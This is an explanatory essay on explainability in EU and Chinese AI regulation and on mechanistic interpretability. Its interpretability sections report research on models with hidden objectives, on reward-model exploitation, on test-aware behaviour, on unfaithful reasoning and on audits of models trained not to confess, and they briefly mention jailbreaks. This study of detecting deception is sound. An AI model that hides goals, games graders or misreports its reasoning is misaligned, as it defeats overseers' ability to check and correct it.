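# Explainability in Chinese and EU AI regulation and mechanistic interpretability in AI safety research

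## What are explainability, transparency and interpretability?

Transparency, explainability and interpretability describe how far people can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Transparency means making facts about a system available, including that it is in use, how its developers built it, what it is for and how well it performs. In law and policy, explainability is the ability of a system or its operator to give people reasons they can understand for the system's outputs. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand either a model or its outputs, depending on the writer. European legislators, Chinese regulators and AI safety researchers all use these terms, though often with different meanings.

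### Why a neural network is opaque

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a bank's program turns down everyone whose debts exceed half their income, a programmer can find the line with that rule and change it. A neural network has no such line. It is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number (a "weight" or "parameter") that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training software, rather than a person, sets these weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error in the outputs and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This cycle may run hundreds of thousands of times before the network performs acceptably, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with China.

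Developers choose a neural network's architecture, training data and training procedure, and they can inspect every weight. A large language model has billions of these weights. Past the first layer, nobody has assigned them a meaning, and each contributes to many different outputs. Developers can therefore see everything in the network and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, treats this as a safety risk in its own right. It describes deep learning as a "black-box or grey-box" process whose faults are hard to correct quickly or to trace to whoever is accountable.

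Secrecy can also make a model opaque. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret. Her example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin thought, judging from its documentation, that people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it. Publishing a neural network's weights would help much less, since its developers already have them and still struggle to understand the network.

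### One refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank has trained a neural network on the records of past borrowers, and the network turns her application into a score. The score falls below the bank's cut-off and the bank refuses her. (Lenders do not always work this way. The American scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a much simpler method, and gave interpretability as a reason, as Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). The neural network is the harder case.)

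The applicant asks why the bank refused her. One good answer is that she earns £30,000 a year and would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who give these figures in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed three aims for such explanations: to help a person understand a decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what to change next time. They argued that none of these aims depends on explaining the system's internal logic. The bank can find the £45,000 figure by feeding altered applications into the network and seeing how the score changes.

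A regulator asks how the bank built and tested the system. The bank can answer with a file that records which borrowers' data went into training, how often the network errs and for which groups of applicants, what the bank meant the system to do, and who decided to put it into service. Brookings defines transparency in similar terms, as what information is available about a system, from its design and training data to its deployment.

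A researcher asks how the network computed the score, meaning which internal features became active on this application, perhaps one that tracks unstable earnings, and how they combined into a number. She would test her account by changing those features and checking whether the score moves as she predicted. People who want this kind of understanding are usually thinking of systems far more powerful than a loan scorer. The American policy group ARI lists the hoped-for benefits as auditing, debugging and controlling such systems.

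Each of these answers can be complete without the other two. The applicant's sentence about her income is true and she can act on it, but the regulator can't learn from it whether the bank ever tested the network on people like her, and the researcher learns only that income matters somehow. The regulator's file may cover fifty thousand past applicants and include nothing about this one, and its diagram of the network's layers shows what the developers designed rather than what the network learned.

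The researcher's account also has gaps, even if she has traced the whole computation. The applicant could do nothing with it, and it would not show where the training data came from or whether a clerk had mistyped the applicant's income. Such data-entry errors are ordinary. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin pointed out that if 1% of entries were wrong, more than half the forms would contain a mistake. A refusal based on a mistyped income would be wrong even if the researcher accurately described how the network processed that figure.

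People can therefore ask to understand a decision, a system together with its operator, or a model's internals, and explaining one of these does not explain the others. Readers can classify a demand for explanation in a law, a standard or a research agenda by what the explanation covers, who receives it, what purpose it serves and how anyone can check it.

| What the explanation covers | Who receives it | Purpose | How to check it |
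|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to refuse this loan | The applicant | To understand, contest or reverse the refusal | Run the application again with the income at £45,000 |
| The system and the bank that operates it | The regulator | To judge whether the bank may use the system, and to hold it to account | Inspect the records and repeat the tests |
| The network's internals | The researcher | To find out what the network has learned and predict how it will behave | Alter an internal feature and compare the new score with the prediction |

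These pairings are typical but not fixed. A regulator might want to see the network's internals. The same decision may also need explaining to a loan officer, who must choose whether to follow or override the network's recommendation. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) works through this case. An explanation that suits one reader can fail completely with another. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, cites research in which lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, received passages of text with the fragments most relevant to the software's classification marked. The paper argues that such output serves developers and is alien to almost everyone else.

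Drafters leave the fourth question open more often than the others. Ramachandram and colleagues observe that many regulations call for transparency, but few define what counts as a sufficient explanation, and most do not specify how to evaluate one.

### Explaining afterwards, or building something simpler

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. For the loan, it might rank the entries on the form by how much each affected the score. For an image classifier, it is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture to which the output is most sensitive. Some methods fit a simpler model that imitates the original on inputs similar to a given case, and offer the simpler model's reasoning as the explanation.

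A counterfactual explanation, like the one about the applicant's £45,000, states a change to the input that would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues meant the smallest such change, but allowed that several different ones may help a person more, since she can alter some facts about herself and not others. The explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts, without describing the network's internal state.

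Inherently simple models make both unnecessary in principle, because a person can read them directly. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a points system like the ones doctors use. Rudin gives a model for predicting arrest within two years that consists entirely of a short rule list. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. An algorithm learned the rules from data, and the model's error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS.

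Lipton's paper was the first to state clearly that "interpretability" covers several aims. He had noticed that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he found that they wanted interpretability for different reasons: trust, the discovery of causes, confidence that a model would work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. In practice, a model can meet some of these aims and not others. He describes one model, trained on hospital records, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who needs treatment first would have been dangerous. A doctor planning to use the model would therefore need to know more than how accurately it predicted outcomes in similar records.

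Lipton divided interpretability techniques into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency techniques address how the model works, a narrower sense of the word than in policy documents, where it mostly concerns disclosure. Post-hoc explanations can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton pointed out that humans are interpretable only in this second way: a loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, although nobody can examine her brain to see how she reached it. He also warned that such reasons can mislead, citing admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial or gender discrimination. He advised anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean and, for post-hoc methods, to show evidence that the explanation achieves its stated objective.

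Rudin went further and argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she reasoned, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the person relying on it cannot tell where. A stand-in model can also reproduce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to match the scores of a tool that does not use it. In the loan example, an imitation might match the network's refusals by using postcodes when the network relies on income. The applicant would then hear a reason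 that predicts the bank's decisions well but is not the actual reason for them. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the output.

This argument is strong against stand-in models, but it does not apply to every explanation, because a statement can be true while leaving most things out. For example, "At £45,000 the bank would have lent" is exactly right about the network if a rerun confirms it, even though it does not copy the network. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change may differ from person to person and that facts outside the database may also matter.

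She recommended using inherently simple models wherever they perform as well as complex ones, and she thought they usually would on structured data with meaningful entries, such as a loan application. The bank may therefore not need its neural network. But Lipton had already remarked that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. And nobody has a short rule list that does what a large language model does, so researchers who want to understand these models have to study the networks themselves.

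### Two words in English, one in Chinese

Many English-speaking specialists use "explainability" for a model's decisions and "interpretability" for its internals. Ramachandram and colleagues, for example, tie interpretability to how a model functions internally and explainability to why it made a particular decision. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants from industry and academia linked explainability to a model's outputs, and 10 linked interpretability to its inner workings. These are majorities, but well short of a convention, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the words as synonyms. Ten years after Lipton's complaint, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors distinguish the two terms and others do not.

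Chinese usually uses one term for both explainability and interpretability, 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng), literally the quality of being explainable. A post on a Chinese programmers' site is titled *模型的可解释性*, "the 可解释性 of models", followed by "Interpretability versus explainability" in English, because the Chinese term doesn't distinguish the two. Translators therefore have to choose an English word. "Interpretability" will probably make a reader at an AI laboratory think of research on the inside of networks, while "explainability" will make a European lawyer think of reasons given to the customer. The Chinese author may have meant either or both, or may never have considered the distinction. TC260's own English text uses "explainability" in a sentence that calls for clear explanation of a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and output results. This covers what both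 researchers and applicants want explained, but doesn't specify who should receive the explanation.

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had each side of their US–China dialogue write its own glossary, so that each would know what the other meant. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) has an entry for 可解释性, translated as "explainability" in the centre's English edition, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The two sides' entries for explainability are fairly close. Both call for reasons that people can understand, and both mention the process behind the output. The entries for "transparency" differ more, although that word looks much easier to translate. Brookings treats transparency as a matter of whether information about a system is available, while Tsinghua CISS requires that people can understand, explain and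 trust how the system works, and that transparency does not harm national interests.

A Chinese standards drafter, an EU official and a safety researcher could therefore all endorse a call for transparent and explainable AI while each having in mind a different answer to the woman who wanted a loan. Their use of the same words may not mean that they have the same aim.

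## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what can it show today?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer the researcher's question about which internal features of the loan network produced the score and how they combined. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) breaks the work into three steps: dividing a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

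Much of this work is motivated by safety concerns. Developers normally test a language model by sending it prompts and reading the answers. Suppose training has left a model with an unintended objective, and the model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test. Its answers would then match those of a harmless model, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't help. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this kind of testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already detect when they are being evaluated. Researchers hope that the computation behind an answer will reveal a hidden objective, a deception or the recognition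 of a test even when the answer itself looks fine.

### Features as directions

When a network processes an input, every unit outputs a number, called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input. The activations of one layer form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each unit. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at each layer.

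A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as unstable earnings on a loan form or a mention of Texas in a sentence. Most units respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call such units polysemantic. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead. Their working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction and is present to the extent that the activation vector points that way. To measure this, they take the dot product, multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. If a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation vector is (3, 1), the dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

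With directions, a network can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Take a layer with two units and three features to represent. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the three features have to share. The fairest arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks turn negative values into zero, which here leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present, the activation vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature that is present shows up at half its true strength. If all three are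 present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same activation vector as when no feature is present.

Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. This is plausibly the case in language, since any one sentence involves very few of the things a model has learned about. The example also shows why inspecting single units fails. The first unit's output changes with all three features, and nobody could tell from that unit alone that there were three.

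Real models do this on a vast scale. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

### Finding the directions

A linear probe is the simplest way to find a direction. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, for instance harmful and harmless requests, and records the model's activation vector a for each. The researcher then fits a direction w and a constant b so that the score w · a + b is high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and needs labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding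 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has named beforehand. An autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector a into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, … zₘ, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild a by adding up learned directions d₁, d₂, … dₘ in those amounts:

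â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the z's to zero so that a few directions account for each input. Some versions count the active z's instead of adding them up. A larger λ favors sparsity over accuracy. Researchers then read the passages on which a given z is highest and name the feature after what the passages share, or have a language model name it.

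The penalty can cause an autoencoder to learn features that aren't real. In the two-unit example, suppose the first and second features are both present, so a = (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the true directions sets z₁ and z₂ to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has room for a fourth direction, it can learn (0.5, 0.87) itself and rebuild the vector just as well from that direction alone, for a penalty of only λ. The list of features would then include one that combines two real ones. Partly because of distortions like this, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in March 2025 that current autoencoders are far from recovering a true set of concepts. They were also unsure whether such a set exists.

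### Intervention as the test

Probes and autoencoders both find patterns in a model's activations. To show that a pattern helps produce the output, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose the last layer of the loan network has three units and computes the score as 4h₁ + h₂ + 0h₃, with a cut-off of 8. One applicant produces the activations (2, 3, 5), scores 11 and gets the loan. Another produces (1, 1, 1), scores 5 and is refused. The researcher reruns the refused application three times, each time replacing one activation with its value from the approved application.

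| Activation copied into the refused run | New score | Share of the 6-point gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (from 1 to 2) | 9 | 67% |
| h₂ (from 1 to 3) | 7 | 33% |
| h₃ (from 1 to 5) | 5 | 0% |

Only the first replacement turns the refusal into an approval. The third unit differs most between the two applicants, and a probe would identify it if that difference held across many applicants, but the unit has no effect on the decision. The formula makes this clear in such a small example, but a real network has many layers between the activation and the output, so the researcher has to run the network to find out.

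Steering also changes activations, by adding a multiple of a chosen direction while the model runs. The direction can come from an autoencoder or from the difference in activations between opposite kinds of prompts, such as prompts for honest and dishonest replies. Amodei recounts that Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Pushing a model far from its normal activations can damage it in ways unrelated to the feature, so *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting whether the model still works normally otherwise.

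### Tracing one answer

Patching tests one part of a model at a time. With attribution graphs, published in 2025, Anthropic tried to trace the whole chain from prompt to answer. Because the model's own units are polysemantic, the researchers first train a replacement model, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It has a more readable component in place of part of each layer and is trained to imitate the original. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers compute which features influenced which others and draw these influences as a graph. They then remove the links that made little difference and group features with related meanings by hand.

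One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered Austin. It could have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or first worked out that the state was Texas. The graph showed that it did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, and there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

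These findings described the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. That result is hard to explain unless the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

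In another case, a model's account of its own reasoning was unfaithful, in the sense used in the previous section. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation it could not do, involving the cosine of 23423, and an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and arrived at the user's answer. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match. The researchers had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find, though, and they point out that an auditor often won't have one.

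The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and say that even these capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the gaps come from the method itself. Wherever the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains an "error node" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, so it could not show why the model used the user's hint in the cosine example.

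### Searching for a planted objective

For safety, the important case is a model with an objective its auditors don't know about. No naturally occurring example has been confirmed, so researchers build their own to practise on. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams with different kinds of access tried to identify it. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The training data described these biases, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and further training penalised the model for mentioning them. The model also learned to exploit biases it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggests that it had a general objective of getting high grades from reward models.

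According to Amodei, several teams found the flaw, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This was encouraging but doesn't show that the tools were needed.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, responded almost exclusively to descriptions of the grader's biases. The feature was active for all 100 short questions when they were laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but for only 1 without that layout. One of the biases favoured poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing this feature and a few related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. In a conversation about law schools, suppressing the features cut the share of samples in which the model urged the user to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it urged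 the user to vote from 56% to 0%.

The chocolate habit ran mostly through other pathways, apparently because the model had been trained on it directly. Suppressing the features still changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. These are good causal results, but the researchers already knew the objective when they looked for it.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much internal tools add when the investigator starts without that knowledge. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the model freely, received one additional tool at a time, and succeeded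 if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools, which used only the model's inputs and outputs. The most successful one raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which use the model's weights or activations, did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the suspect model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

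Sheshadri and colleagues found that some failures were due to the investigating agent, which sometimes failed to use the right evidence when tools found it, or to separate it from noise. A stronger agent might therefore get more out of the same tools. The results are more worrying for the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. Even the best black-box tools helped little with these models, and tools that had worked on easier models often reduced the success rate.

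Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, isolated a problem that also affects the auditing game. If clever questioning alone would reveal the flaw, a team that succeeds with internal tools has not shown that the tools helped. They trained 720 small language models, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten facts. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation citing irrelevant facts, and others learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

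When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they did not, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods measure how sensitive the output is to each fact and are closely related to the saliency maps in the previous section. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think this is because most of the tools mainly detected which facts the model was reading and their values, and much less which facts decided the answer. As with the third unit in the loan example, information can be present in a model without affecting its output.

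The models in *Pando* have only 2 billion parameters and the rules are simple, which limits how far the result extends. But the paper reasonably treats this setup as a favourable one, in which a tool ready for real audits should do well. Almost all such evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* compares a suspect model's features with those of a panel of other models. It acknowledges that its controlled evidence covers three artificial objectives. Its method would also miss a mechanism that every model on the panel shared.

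Developers have nonetheless begun to use internal analysis on models they plan to release. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's examination of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude as an example of interpretability with a concrete use. Anthropic has also used steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress that recognition, its good behaviour in the ordinary test was partly a response to being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) notes that simple steering was more effective than complex methods in this work on Claude Sonnet. Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks because most of the methods require direct access to weights and activations (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), which the companies that own the most powerful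 models usually keep private.

### Autoencoders against probes

Smith and colleagues, like much of the field, had spent years working on sparse autoencoders, and wanted to know whether these could do anything useful that a simpler tool could not. They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model. The training set had 4,046 examples, some with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, including jailbreaks that did not appear in the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words.

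An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a scale where 1 means that every harmful request ranked above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well on unfamiliar examples, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

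The model might have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. In that case, the autoencoder was working as intended and the probe had combined many concepts. Alternatively, the autoencoder might have missed a concept that was there. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, but a probe trained on the rebuilt activations performed worse than one trained on the originals, so the rebuilding had lost relevant information. They decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

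Smith and colleagues also reported a success with the autoencoder, whose features showed them that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected this before the comparison, which helped the probe too. In a parallel project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found this kind of flaw in training data equally well with simpler methods. However, Smith and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse.

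Later papers raised doubts about the features themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on networks that had learned nothing because their weights were random. In many settings, features from these autoencoders scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained networks, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known and found that they recovered 9% of those features.

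### Whether the field can deliver

Amodei is the most prominent optimist. He wants something like a medical scan that would very likely reveal whether an AI model tends to lie or seek power, is vulnerable to jailbreaks or has other faults. In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He feared that AI would become extremely powerful first. He also said interpretability was too immature for governments to require it.

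A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, that the project rests on a mistake. They compare large networks to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain people neuron by neuron. Large networks, too, may contain no mechanism simple enough for a person to understand. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they argue that nobody would have needed so large a model if a paragraph could capture what it does. A summary that leaves out the exceptions wouldn't help either, because the danger often lies in rare situations.

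Their argument is persuasive against a complete description of a model, but weaker against the more limited findings an auditor might want. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had good evidence for a short statement about a very large network, namely that it represents the grader's biases in every conversation and that suppressing this representation changes its behaviour. Smith and colleagues similarly say that detecting deception may require only a decent approximation. This doesn't answer the objection about exceptions, however. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances could pass an inspection based on an approximation, and that is the kind of model safety researchers most want to catch.

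Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's past results. Saliency maps sometimes barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model performed one task, and the parts it identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns after more than a decade have been "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which studies representations spread across many units and steers them directly.

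The success of plain probes fits their view, since a probe detects a pattern across a whole layer without explaining how the network computes it. But their alternative also has to compete with simpler methods. Honesty steering hindered the investigator in *AuditBench*, and Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods.

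Nanda's doubts are narrower, and he once held the position he criticises. He accepts that behavioural tests can't rule out deception by a very capable system, but argues that people who conclude interpretability can are not holding it to the same standard. Superposition and the errors in every current tool prevent very confident conclusions, even if the model does nothing to disguise its internal states. Proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is harder still, because researchers might have missed one. He takes "highly reliable" to mean roughly 99.9%. Without a breakthrough, he doesn't expect either approach to reach that level for systems far more intelligent than people. He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of other methods.

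Readers of Nanda's essay disagreed about how useful interpretability could be. One proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and discard the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover far less than that, even of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that a model rebuilt from the understood parts could still carry unwanted behaviour in features whose labels were slightly wrong. A third reader argued that companies work hard to make a commercial model's answers sound friendly, so the answers may be a poorer guide than they are in experiments, and the internals a comparatively better one. Another doubted that internal evidence alone would convince other people that a model was deceptive. This matters for using these methods in regulation, because the person who has to be convinced usually didn't run the analysis.

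By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with current models. In an interview that year on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, but partial understanding could still be useful.

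*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new course, arguing that if researchers must beat black-box methods on a practical task, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Orgad and colleagues favour the practical approach and propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, while leaving room for exploratory work. Barez and colleagues list ambitious and pragmatic interpretability among six current orientations, and say it is still unclear whether present methods suit the failures that behavioural testing misses.

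The argument is harder to settle because researchers don't agree on what belongs to the field. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that people use "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and cite a 2024 paper by Saphra and Wiegreffe on the subject. Hendrycks and Hiscott count saliency maps among the field's failures, while Barez and colleagues list them as a separate family of methods. The critics propose representation engineering as an alternative to the field, but Barez and colleagues include it in their survey of the field. The probe that caught nearly every harmful request is one of the field's successes if the field includes any study of a model's internals, but if the work must give a tested account of causes, the probe is the simple baseline that beat the field's favourite tool.

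## What does EU law require to be explained, and to whom?

In the EU, a bank that refuses someone a loan because of a computer's score must give that person an explanation. The company that built the scoring system must give the bank different information, so that the bank's staff can use the score sensibly, and must keep a much longer file ready for the authorities. These duties come mainly from two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers the use of personal data with any technology. The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets rules for AI systems according to how risky their use is, and separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as large language models.

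The AI Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. The Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its overview of the law, *AI Act*, that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

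### The person affected

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes fully automated decisions about people has to tell them so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Since both articles normally apply before any decision is made, the information can only be general. Article 15 lets the person request the same information later, including after a refusal.

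Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

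Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71 does. It lists safeguards for automated decisions, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and these include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered passages before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled the argument.

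The earlier ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

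SCHUFA, the credit agency, argued that it made no decision about applicants. If the Court had agreed, applicants could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the lender, which made the decision, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court avoided this by reading "decision" broadly. According to the ruling's text, as reproduced by the South African law firm Michalsons, calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore owes the applicant meaningful information about the logic, even if a bank clerk signs off on whatever the score suggests. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the scoring.

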